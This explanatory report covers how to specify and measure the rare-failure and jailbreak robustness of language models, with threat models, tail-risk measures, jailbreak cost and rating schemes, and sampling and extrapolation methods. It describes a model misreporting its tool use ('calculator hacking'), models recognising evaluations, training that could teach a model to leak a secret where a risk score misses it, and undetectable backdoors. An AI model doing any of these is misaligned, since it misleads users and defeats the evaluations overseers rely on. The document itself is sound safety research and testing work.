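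The fourth possible attacker is a third party who controls only a web page or an email that somebody's agent will read. This attacker often can't see how the agent responds and has to guess what the user asked for. They may also have to write text that wouldn't look odd to a human reader. But one page can reach many agents, and its author doesn't need an account with the developer.

The order of moves matters because an attack method fixed in advance produces a fixed distribution of inputs. Defending against it is an ordinary average-case problem, since the defender can train on samples from that distribution. An attacker who moves second can adapt the attack to the finished model, as the later Go attackers did with each improved version of KataGo, so the defender has no fixed distribution to sample from.

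A threat model can also assume too powerful an attacker. Gilmer and colleagues endorse older advice to assume that very little about a system will stay secret, but warn that an attacker who knows everything may be unrealistic. For example, a social media site might ban someone after one prohibited upload, which would make it hard for an attacker to run thousands of test queries.

### Choosing the quantity to bound

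Let L be the loss on a randomly drawn input. Its p-quantile, written F<sup>−1</sup>(p), is the smallest value that L stays at or below with probability at least p. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) treats several common risk measures as weighted averages of these quantiles:

$$R_\psi=\int_0^1 F^{-1}(p)\,d\psi(p)$$

Here ψ distributes a total weight of 1 over the values of p. Spreading the weight evenly from 0 to 1 gives the mean loss. Putting it all at one value, such as p = 0.999, gives a high quantile of the loss (called value at risk in finance). Spreading it evenly from 0.99 to 1 gives the conditional value at risk (CVaR) for the worst 1 percent. Putting it all at p = 1 gives the worst loss.

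There are two other options. A failure rate is the probability that the loss reaches some threshold, regardless of how far the loss exceeds it. Search effort is the money, time or number of queries that a stated search method needs to find a failure. Unlike the other options, search effort can't be calculated from the distribution of L alone, because it also depends on how easily a search can reach the bad inputs.

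Suppose model A faces 1,000 equally likely inputs. It has a loss of 0.01 on 990 of them, 0.5 on nine and 10 on one. Then

$$\text{mean}=\frac{990(0.01)+9(0.5)+10}{1{,}000}=0.0244,\qquad \text{CVaR (worst 1\%)}=\frac{9(0.5)+10}{10}=1.45$$

and the worst loss is 10. Model B is a little worse on ordinary inputs, with a loss of 0.03 on 990 of them. It has a loss of 0.5 on nine, like model A, but its worst loss is only 1.

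| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean loss | 0.0244 | 0.0352 |
| Failure rate (loss of at least 0.5) | 1% | 1% |
| 99.9% quantile | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| CVaR, worst 1% | 1.45 | 0.55 |
| Worst loss | 10 | 1 |

Model A has the lower mean loss, and model B has the lower CVaR and worst loss. The failure rate and the quantile are the same for both. Model A's quantile would still be 0.5 if its worst input had a loss of a million, because a quantile doesn't depend on the size of the losses beyond it.

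The result also depends on how large a tail the developer picks. Model B has the lower CVaR for any tail smaller than 46 percent of inputs, and model A for any larger one. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, doubt that one tail size suits every application. *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (2023) instead uses second-order stochastic dominance. In its strict form, this ranks one model above another only if its CVaR is at least as good for every tail size. That avoids an arbitrary choice of tail size, but it often leaves models unranked, as it does with A and B.

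A requirement that mentions CVaR should also specify which distribution's tail it covers. In the training objective that Liu and colleagues start from, the tail is the worst share of the possible answers to each prompt, and the objective then averages over prompts. This addresses bad answers that the model samples by chance, but still gives rare prompts very little weight.

Real models can also rank differently on the mean and the tail. In *SHARP*, Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026) had three AI judges score the harm in eleven models' answers to 901 socially sensitive prompts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a slightly lower mean than Gemini 1.5 Pro (0.449 against 0.463) but a higher CVaR over the worst 5 percent of prompts (3.782 against 3.499). They propose admitting only models whose CVaR is below a fixed limit, and a limit of 3.6 would admit Gemini 1.5 Pro and exclude Claude 3.5 Sonnet.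 But they also warn that models ranked close together may be statistically indistinguishable. No other pair of the eleven models swapped order, so the mean was a decent guide to the tail on this test.

A more recent measure is the cost of finding a failure. The nonprofit FAR.AI reports it in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), which accompanied a minimal standard for safeguards. Using one set of publicly documented techniques, finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 on Grok 4.5 and about $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The same search found none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so FAR.AI puts the cost for those models above $14,200. The Grok and Gemini figures are upper limits on what an attacker needs to spend, but the $14,200 is a lower limit only for attackers who search the way FAR.AI did.

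### From expected traffic to an acceptable rate

For chance failures, the developer can derive the requirement from the expected traffic. If a product handles N inputs a year and the developer will tolerate m incidents a year on average, the failure rate p must satisfy

$$p\le \frac{m}{N}$$

Take an email agent that reads 100 million messages a year, and suppose its developer will accept one leaked mailbox a year. The acceptable rate is 1 in 100 million. This still leaves a 63 percent chance of at least one leak in any given year, if leaks occur independently. To have a 95 percent chance of a year with none, the developer needs

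$$e^{-Np}\ge 0.95,\quad\text{so}\quad p\le\frac{0.051}{N}$$

or about 1 in 2 billion, which is nearly 20 times stricter. If only a tenth of the failures did any actual harm, the developer could allow ten times as many, but would then need evidence for the tenth.

The calculation breaks down once someone chooses the inputs. Let a be the number of attack messages in a year and s the share of them that succeed. The expected number of incidents is now

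$$Np+as$$

and s can be large even when p is tiny. Suppose the agent exactly meets its requirement of 1 in 100 million, and an attacker finds an email that works 30 percent of the time and sends it to 1,000 users. The expected number of leaks rises from 1 to 301, although the model hasn't changed. Gilmer and colleagues give the network trained on concentric spheres as an example of this problem.

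One way to rescue the average is to estimate what share q of the inputs will come from attackers. Suppose a defence raises the error rate on ordinary inputs by c and lowers it on attacks by g. It reduces the total number of errors if

$$q\,g>(1-q)\,c,\quad\text{that is, if}\quad q>\frac{c}{c+g}$$

Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison of image classifiers in which this threshold was 7.1 percent. This means that, over equal numbers of attacked and ordinary inputs, the defence prevented about 13 errors on attacked inputs for each one it added on ordinary inputs. Below that share, the undefended model makes fewer mistakes. The comparison treats all errors as equally bad. If a successful attack does a thousand times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, the threshold falls to less than 1 in 10,000. The comparison also assumes that q stays constant, but attackers tend to send more inputs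 once an attack works.

A requirement that covers attackers has to state their resources. The requirement might be that an attacker who has no access to the model's parameters and spends up to $50,000 should not be able to cause the failure. A success rate also has to state the number of attempts allowed, because the rate for one attempt doesn't measure how likely a persistent attacker is to succeed. In November 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, put the chance that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons succeeds at 5.7 percent for Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra.

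### Rating jailbreaks by their consequences

Some successful attacks deserve a stronger response than others. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum published a draft Jailbreak Rating Framework for jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* compares it to CVSS, the standard system for rating software vulnerabilities. An assessor gives each jailbreak four scores, each from 0 to 3.

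| Score | Meaning of 0 | Meaning of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No improvement on existing models or tools | Similar to the model with no safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one specific action or target | Works across at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack without redesign |
| Ease of deployment | A highly knowledgeable person has to steer it | A novice can run an automated attack with little effort |
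| Ease of discovery | Takes heavy spending, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

Capability gain and scope measure severity, and the two ease scores measure likelihood. The assessor adds severity and likelihood to get a final rating from low to critical. Capability gain also sets a minimum and a maximum for the rating, so a trick that everyone knows but that unlocks nothing new can't get a high rating just because it is easy to use.

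Expected harm is severity multiplied by likelihood, but the scores can be added if each extra point stands for a several-fold increase, because adding points then multiplies the underlying quantities. Anthropic designed its July draft in roughly this way, with each level several times as serious as the one below. It published that draft after the temporary withdrawal of Claude Fable 5, and the Forum's version closely resembles it. In Anthropic's version, a capability gain of zero ends the scoring, and assessors can raise the calculated level but not lower it.

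The scope score reflects the difference between universal jailbreaks and those that work for only one or a few prompts. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, illustrates this with "Do Anything Now", an early ChatGPT jailbreak that people could add to almost any restricted question to get an answer.

A jailbreak's rating can fall over time even if the model never changes. Anthropic imagines a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software. This would have been a serious jailbreak in December 2021 if no other tool could find the flaw. Today every scanner detects it, so the capability gain is zero. Under the Forum's draft, ordinary security practices should deal with a jailbreak that scores zero, though it may still be harmful.

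Kumari reports in *Explained* that Microsoft similarly judges an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access, and not by the jailbreak technique alone. The Forum's draft framework helps developers decide which known jailbreak to fix first. They can't use it to estimate how many remain undiscovered, so it isn't enough on its own to show that a model meets a requirement. The Forum is taking comments until December 21 and advises against relying on the draft before then.

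### Guarantees or higher costs?

Researchers disagree about what the requirement should be. Some want a guarantee that no input in a stated set causes the failure. Others think real attackers have limited budgets and that defenders should make attacks too expensive to be worthwhile.

One argument for guarantees is that defences without them have a bad record. Gilmer and colleagues recount that by 2018, researchers had shown that 18 proposed defences for image classifiers were weaker than first reported. The original tests had relied on particular methods of searching for attacks, and a better method might find attacks that those missed. A proof would cover every attack in a specified set, including those nobody has thought of, which matters most when even one failure is unacceptable.

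The set of changes a requirement covers may leave out what an attacker would actually do. Gilmer and colleagues examined a classifier of handwritten digits that nobody had yet broken under its own rules, which allowed only a small change to each pixel. When they changed the background freely but left the digit readable, the defence failed every time. Drawing a line across the image also worked well, with a median of six queries. Attackers often have no need to hide their changes. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign, for example, can knock the sign over. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product whose attackers would need an undetectable change to an image and couldn't find a compelling one.

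Gilmer and colleagues use such examples to argue for realistic threat models that include the economics of an attack, but they don't go as far as making cost the target. Some later work comes closer. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) finds it unclear how the usual definition of robustness applies to deployed systems, whose attackers have other methods. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews attacks that others had described as real-world cases. In some of them, academics had attacked a system without malice, and it wasn't clear who else would want to attack it. For each case, the paper looks for the remedy that would reduce the risk with the least time and money.

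Evidence from network intrusion detection, where software looks for signs of hacking in network traffic, supports this position. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) cites a study in which Apruzzese and colleagues could not identify any real attacker who used gradients, the calculations behind most academic attacks. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the point and adds that the most practical attacks are simple changes that require no knowledge of the model.

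This evidence applies only partly to chatbots. Outsiders can't normally query an intrusion detector, but anyone can query a public chatbot, and a jailbreak doesn't require gradients. The cost of an attack is also changing, since AI models can now do much of the searching. The cost per user of a universal jailbreak also falls as more people use it. If one costs $14,200 to find and 10,000 people share the cost, each pays $1.42, while someone who reads it on a forum pays nothing.

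Making attacks harder therefore works best against attackers who want money and whose successes the defender can notice and correct, as with spam. It works much less well against a group that wants to cause mass casualties and needs to succeed only once. A guarantee would be better against such a group, but nobody can currently offer one for everything a general-purpose model might say. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* reports little expectation that anyone can truly certify a model as safe. Guarantees are more realistic for narrow actions outside the model. If correctly written code stops an email agent from sending to addresses its user hasn't approved, no prompt can make the agent email them.

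## Estimating rare failures from ordinary samples

After deciding how rare a failure must be in ordinary use, a developer has to check whether it is that rare. They can run the model on a random sample of typical inputs and count the failures, but the count provides little information about failures so rare that the sample probably contains none. To estimate how often these occur, researchers either make the failure more common on purpose and correct for this afterwards, or measure how close the model comes to failing and extrapolate.

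### Counting failures

Suppose a developer tests n independent inputs and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5 percent:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\quad\text{so}\quad p\approx\frac{\ln 20}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

After a million tests without a failure, the failure rate could therefore be as high as 3 in a million. At two billion messages a day, that rate would mean 6,000 failures a day. The true number may be much lower, but the test doesn't show this. One failure in the n tests raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

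The email agent in the previous section needed a failure rate of 1 in 100 million to average one leaked mailbox a year. To show this by counting failures in tests, its developer would need 300 million tests without a leak, as many messages as the agent reads in three years. To show that a year without any leaks is 95 percent likely, the developer would need almost 6 billion such tests, or 59 years of messages.

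Public test sets are too small to rule out rare failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) reviews eight of them, the largest with 2,100 prompts. If a model gives no harmful answer to the 520 prompts in AdvBench, the 95 percent upper bound on its failure rate is 0.57 percent, or about one prompt in 174. A model that fails on one such prompt in 1,000 has a 59 percent chance of a perfect score. Getting that chance below 5 percent takes about 3,000 prompts, more than any of the eight sets contains.

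The bound also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the tester notices every failure. If a grader misses half of a model's failures, the bound doubles to 6/n. Drug trials can miss side effects in the same way, so when a trial reports none, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked.

It is also easy to run tests that aren't independent, since a million answers to one question provide no evidence about other questions. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compares zero and near-zero results that AI developers have published. OpenAI counted repeated runs of a single task, while Anthropic counted tasks and allowed 30 attempts at each, so the two counts aren't interchangeable. Readers need to know the number of tests to calculate a bound from a reported 0 percent.

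All this applies to failures that the developer has already defined. Testers may also want to know how likely the next input is to reveal a kind of failure they have never seen. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives an upper bound on this probability that holds throughout testing with high confidence, so the developer can check it after every test and stop once it is low enough. The bound has to depend on the test results, because a system could in principle have so many different rare failures that new ones keep appearing.

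### Replaying past conversations

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes Deployment Simulation, an OpenAI method that tests a new model on conversations users had with an earlier one. OpenAI removes identifying details, picks user messages at random, and keeps each conversation up to and including the chosen message. The new model then writes the next reply. An automated audit searches these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and a grading model counts the known kinds. The share of replies with a given fault is the forecast of that fault's rate in deployment. After release, OpenAI runs the same graders on real traffic to check the forecast.

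In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. Their forecasts had a median error of a factor of 1.5, so for a true rate of 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7. The largest errors were roughly ten times as big.

The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 replay its own traffic. A perfect simulation would have reproduced the real rate, but most of the largest errors remained. They therefore came mainly from technical differences between the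 replay and the live product, rather than from the age of the conversations. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about a factor of 2.5.

A simpler forecast is that every fault will stay as common as it was in the previous model. The simulation was no more accurate than this on average over the 20 faults that OpenAI tracked for GPT-5.4, partly because many rates hardly changed. But it was closer for eight of the 11 faults whose rates rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5.

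Agents are harder to replay, because their actions depend on files and websites that have since changed, and an untested model shouldn't act on live systems. Williams and colleagues had a second model simulate the result of each tool call. They gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code as it stood at the time and a database of past tool results. A judge was then shown a real recording and a simulated one and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one 49.5 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. When the second model didn't have these aids, the judge chose the simulated one only 11.6 percent of the time.

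Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's logs. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Their forecasts of fault rates were within a factor of about three on average, but the errors for six agent-related faults were about 37 times larger than for the rest. Sheahan and Carroll note that a sample of this size has a 95 percent chance of containing at least one case of a fault that occurs in 0.003 percent of replies, which follows from the 3/n rule.

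The same sample-size limit applies when the method uses private data. OpenAI estimates that the lowest failure rate its experiments could detect was about one in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of a million has only about a 10 percent chance of including one. More computing power makes rarer failures detectable, but only in proportion to the number of replies simulated.

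### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Replaying a conversation once shows only one of the answers a model might give. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters, using 313 harmful requests to five small open models, without any jailbreak. The researchers first took one "greedy" answer to each request, where the model always picks its most likely next token. They then sampled 10,000 answers to each request at random and used a grading model to look for harmful ones.

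| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B looks about as safe as Phi-4 in the greedy test, but repeated sampling shows a large difference between them. The percentages don't apply to current commercial models, because these models are small and the grader may have wrongly marked some answers as harmful.

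The experiment took more than 3 million answers per model. To measure a failure's probability rather than only bound it, a developer has to see several failures. If a sample is expected to contain m failures, the estimate's typical relative error is about 1/√m. For a failure with probability 1 in 100,000, a million answers give about ten failures and an error of roughly 30 percent.

### Importance sampling

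Importance sampling gets around this by drawing answers from a different model that fails more often. Let π be the target model and q the modified one. The developer samples k answers o<sub>1</sub>, …, o<sub>k</sub> from q and estimates the elicitation probability of query x under π as

$$\hat p(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{\pi(o_i\mid x)}{q(o_i\mid x)}\,B(o_i)$$

As before, B is 1 for a bad answer and 0 otherwise. The fraction is a weight that corrects for how much more often q produces that answer than π does. The estimate is right on average as long as q can produce every bad answer that π can.

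Suppose the target gives one particular bad answer with probability 1 in 100,000, and the modified model gives it half the time. Of 100 answers from the modified model, about 50 are bad, each with a weight of 0.00001/0.5 = 0.00002. The estimate is then 50 × 0.00002/100 = 0.00001, which matches the true probability, and its typical error is about 10 percent. Direct sampling would need about 10 million answers for the same precision.

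Real savings are usually much smaller, because a model can express the same harmful content in many ways, each with its own weight. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, explain how this variation can make an estimate badly wrong. An answer's weight is a product of one ratio per token, so small differences between the models multiply over a long answer. If the modified model rarely gives some of the target's bad answers, most samples contain none of them and the estimate is too low. Occasionally a sample does contain one, and its very large weight makes the estimate far too high.

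Angell and colleagues create the modified model by adding a fixed vector to the target's internal activations, which makes refusals less likely. They keep the modified model close to the target, for example by switching back to the target after the first few tokens. Their estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities around 1 in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's parameters.

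Because their estimates needed less computation, Angell and colleagues could also test the effect of rewording a request. Another AI model reworded 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get around any safeguards. In one case, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28 percent. A sample of 10,000 answers is too small to check a figure like 1 in 8 million, but direct sampling confirmed that the riskiest rewordings produced harmful answers in fewer tries. A low probability for one wording is therefore poor evidence about other wordings of the same request.

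Several other methods from 2026 are designed to need fewer samples or to work without a good modified model. Yang and colleagues train a copy of the target to produce the failure, using a signal of how close the copy is to producing it, so they don't need examples of the failure to start. For events with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, this took on average over 800 times less computation than direct sampling, including the training. But these were simple events, such as certain tokens appearing in the output, and the models had at most 2.6 billion parameters. On GPT-2, with 128 answers per estimate, the 95th-percentile error for events rarer than 1 in 10 million was still a factor of about 16. In the same work, an approach from *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), which reaches rare answers through many small changes, found no events rarer than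 about 1 in 100,000.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, use only the original model. They have it write many answers in parallel, pausing at intervals to group the unfinished answers by the model's internal activations. They copy answers in sparsely filled groups, drop some in crowded ones, and adjust the answers' weights so that each group keeps its total probability. This directs more of the sampling to answers with unusual beginnings, and the estimate is right on average however they form the groups.

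Using 1,024 answers from Llama-3.1-8B to requests about illegal goods, Liu and colleagues' method estimated an average failure rate of 0.31 percent. Much heavier direct sampling gave 0.25 percent, and Angell and colleagues' method gave 0.57 percent. The gain was modest for a rarer event, a toxic continuation of a children's story with a probability of about 1 in 80,000, where the best versions of the method needed about half as many samples as direct sampling. Liu and colleagues also point out that a developer can reuse the samples after widening the definition of harm. When they tried this, two methods that had used the old definition to target sampling gave estimates about 60 percent too low.

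Pernice and Aranguri estimated how often a model complies with requests it usually refuses by extrapolating from less safe versions of it. They took Qwen 3 4B and a version of it that no longer tends to refuse, and blended the two models' token scores in different proportions. Blends close to the unsafe version complied often enough that a few answers were enough to measure the rate. As the blends got closer to the original model, the logarithm of the compliance rate fell roughly in a straight line, so they extended the line to estimate the original's rate.

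They report that their method needed up to 30 times fewer answers than direct sampling and gave better results than importance sampling. However, they tested whether the method could separate prompts that the model answered at least once in 100,000 tries from prompts it never answered, which is easier than estimating the probability accurately. They also ran importance sampling without the tuning that Angell and colleagues found reduces its error.

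### When the inputs vary

These methods fix the query and sample the answers. Wu and Hilton at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) studied the opposite case, which they call low-probability estimation. Their model always outputs its most likely next token, and they estimate the share of random inputs that make it output a particular token. They chose tokens with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000 and allowed each estimation method about 65,000 runs of the model, so direct sampling would almost always have found nothing.

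Importance sampling, using inputs that make the token more likely, again gave the most accurate estimates. The alternative fits a probability distribution to the model's internal activations or output scores and calculates how much of it lies in the region where the failure occurs. This was less accurate, but it doesn't require anyone to find a failing input. ARC gives the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Finding an input with a given hash is infeasible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. Goldwasser and colleagues constructed backdoors that pose a similar difficulty, because no efficient search finds their triggers.

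The setting was very artificial. The models had one to four layers, the inputs were strings of unrelated tokens, and a developer worried about one specific token could just block it. Parulekar and Liu (2026) revisited the problem in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* and found that, for the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no triggering inputs, so its estimate was zero. The best of ARC's activation methods avoids estimates of zero but tends to overestimate.

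Their own method splits the rare event into a series of less rare ones. For example, a 1-in-a-million event can be split into six successive steps, each with a 1-in-10 probability. The method did better than ARC's older activation method for two of the three model sizes when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted for much more, the ARC method's tendency to overestimate became an advantage. That weighting makes sense for catastrophic failures, because an underestimate can lead a developer to release a model that should have stayed in testing.

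### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

A developer might know the elicitation probability of every query in a test set and still not know how bad the worst query after release will be. Jones and colleagues estimate this from the pattern among the riskiest test queries. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score

$$\psi=-\ln(-\ln p)$$

which rises with p and spreads out very small probabilities. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries with a score above ψ. For a large family of distributions, extreme value theory (the statistics of maxima) predicts that far enough into the tail

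$$\ln S(\psi)\approx a\psi+b$$

for some constants a and b. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to rarer queries.

For example, suppose 1 percent of test queries have an elicitation probability p of at least one in a million, and 0.1 percent have at least one in 10,000. Between these points, −ln p falls from 13.82 to 9.21, a factor of 1.5. On a straight line, each further tenfold step in rarity divides −ln p by 1.5 again.

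| Rarity of the query | −ln p | Score ψ | Elicitation probability p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | 13.82 | −2.63 | 0.0001% |
| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 9.21 | −2.22 | 0.01% |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 6.14 | −1.81 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 4.09 | −1.41 | 1.7% |

A test of 1,000 such queries with one answer each would almost certainly find no failures. But among 100,000 queries, the developer should expect about one that fails at least once in 60 tries.

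Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 machine-written queries for each substance. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of settings, 72 percent were that close. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

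A factor of ten is a wide margin, but it can still be informative when the probabilities range over dozens of orders of magnitude. In most of the tests, Jones and colleagues also took a shortcut by calculating the probability of one fixed harmful sentence instead of every answer that would give the same help. In a smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled whole answers and looked for a keyword. In 75 percent of cases, they correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed one half. Importance sampling could replace the shortcut, and Angell and colleagues used their estimates for 30 percent of the reworded requests to forecast fairly accurately the highest risk among the other 70 percent.

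### Where the straight line fails

Both groups drew their test queries and their "deployment" queries from the same pool, which makes forecasting easier. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the line on real user prompts from WildChat that were labeled "toxic". The score measured the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest score was too low for all eleven models, which had 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they chose for its large error, the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60.

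They separate the forecast error into parts, one of which is noise from the small number of points. This noise affects every model in the same way apart from scale. With ten points, it tends to make forecasts too high, which fits the results of Jones and colleagues. Another part arises if the true tail is curved. The forecast is then too low if the scores grow faster than the line and too high if they grow more slowly.

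The most serious error comes from a type of input missing from the test. Suppose the queries in the table above also include a special type, one in 10,000, that causes a failure half the time. A test of 1,000 queries has a 90 percent chance of containing none of them. The developer would then fit the same line and forecast 1.7 percent for the 1-in-100,000 query, but the true figure would be 50 percent. A better curve wouldn't help, because the ordinary queries contain no information about the special type.

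Importance sampling could find inputs that cause rare failures if the tester knew where to look. Schwarzer and Niekum add that it deliberately causes many failures, so the testing itself may be dangerous if the failures are severe. This is one reason to keep working on extrapolation.

### Training a model to be easier to forecast

Since no forecaster can predict the special type from ordinary queries, Schwarzer and Niekum change the model instead. They repeatedly split a large set of inputs at random into a small test set and a large "deployment" set. They fit the line to the small set, measure its squared error in predicting the highest scores in the large one, and adjust the model's parameters to reduce that error.

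A model can also become more predictable by failing consistently. In an early version without safeguards against this, the squared forecast error on new data fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of a failure rose from about 11 percent to over 50 percent. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore block any part of an adjustment that would directly raise an input's risk score.

In the main experiment, a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, played a game in which it had to keep a password secret. About 0.3 percent of the prompts were attacks optimised against the model, so a test set of 44 prompts usually had none and a deployment set of 891 usually had some. Training reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60, so the error itself shrank by a factor of nearly eight. Ordinary safety training on the same prompts reduced the squared error by a factor of less than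 six. Both kinds of training made the worst leak about 40 orders of magnitude less likely.

The advantage was less clear in a second experiment, where an agent had to cross a grid with occasional traps. Training for forecastability cut the squared error by a factor of 14, and training the agent to do better cut it by a factor of 15. Training for forecastability led only after a further statistical correction to the forecasts, which raised the factors to 52 and 26 respectively.

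On the toxic WildChat prompts, the first attempts ruined the model's replies. A version that changes the model as little as possible kept the replies normal and cut the squared error by a factor of about three. Forecasts improved for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts.

The remedy is useful only where the training set can be as large as the deployment it simulates and can include the rare types of input. Schwarzer and Niekum tested the trained models only on new examples of types they had trained on, so a type missing from both training and testing could still cause unexpected failures. Training against a risk score can also make the score a worse measure of risk, for instance if the model learns to leak the password later in its reply, where the score doesn't register it. To check for this, they sampled longer replies from a larger model. The original version leaked the password in 388 of 8,064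 replies and the trained version in none.

### Recognised tests and chosen inputs

Every method so far assumes that the model behaves the same in tests as in use. This may be false if the model can distinguish the two. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test. It labeled as tests 98.9 to 100 percent of the records from each of six groups of conventional tests, but only 5.4 percent of real conversations. Obvious cues, such as exam-style questions, seemed to be enough to identify most of the tests. The model's written reasoning mentioned being under evaluation in 27 percent of cases in tests for scheming, compared with 0.02 percent in real use.

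Recognising a test may not change a model's behaviour, but if it does, a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of how the model behaves when it thinks it is being tested. Replayed conversations reduce this problem, since GPT-5.2 classified only 5.1 percent of them as tests. But they can't reveal failures too rare for the method to detect, which may include many of the most serious ones. ARC suggests estimating the failure probability over a distribution broad enough to include every input the model could meet after release, even if each is extremely unlikely. ARC's experiments, with single tokens and four-layer models, are still far from doing this.

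Sampling also can't cover the inputs that attackers will choose after release, because old conversations contain only the attacks that people tried on earlier models. Jones and colleagues assumed that queries after release come from the same distribution as the test queries, and left attackers who adapt to the model for later work. But Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two input distributions can be arbitrarily similar by two standard measures and still differ by any amount in their highest risk scores, if the deployment is large enough. A handful of attackers among a million users could completely change the worst input while hardly changing the overall distribution.

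## Testing with an attacker who adapts and retries

To find out how a model handles inputs designed to break it, a developer needs people or programs to attack it. The result depends on what these attackers know, how many tries they get and whether they learn from failed ones, so two tests of the same model can give very different figures.

### Building the test

The tester starts from the threat model, which specifies the attacker's goal and access. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of access to the AI model. At the highest, the attacker has all the model's parameters and can calculate how any change to the input would affect the output. At the middle level, the attacker doesn't have the parameters but can send inputs and see the probabilities the model gives to possible outputs. At the lowest, the attacker sees only the final answer,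 like an ordinary chatbot user.

The attacker in the test should also know how the defence works, since little about a system is likely to stay secret. If a defence works only while nobody knows about it, the developer should find that out before release.

The attack is a loop. The attacker proposes an input, the system responds, a grader scores how close the response came to the failure, and the attacker uses the score to choose the next input. This continues until the attacker succeeds or runs out of budget, which can be measured in attempts, time, money or computing. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the company spent over 700,000 GPU-hours searching automatically for universal jailbreaks, equivalent to running one A100 chip for about 80 years.

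Testers can count an attacker's successes per attempt or per scenario, and readers can easily confuse the two. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, an automated attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. It succeeded in 0.56 percent of attempts (about 45 of 8,000), but at least once in 32.5 percent of scenarios (13 of 40). The per-scenario rate is more relevant to someone facing an attacker who keeps retrying.

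### Why fixed attack sets mislead

The easiest adversarial test is to rerun attacks that worked in the past. This is useful for checking that old problems haven't come back, but it is a flawed measure of security because developers can train against those attacks and real attackers can use others.

Researchers learned the need to test with adaptive attackers from work on image classifiers, including the 18 defences whose weaknesses Gilmer and colleagues recounted. In a single 2017 paper, two researchers bypassed ten methods for detecting manipulated images. Nasr and colleagues write that variants of known, simple attacks regularly broke defences published at leading conferences. Usually, someone had redesigned the attack to target the specific defence.

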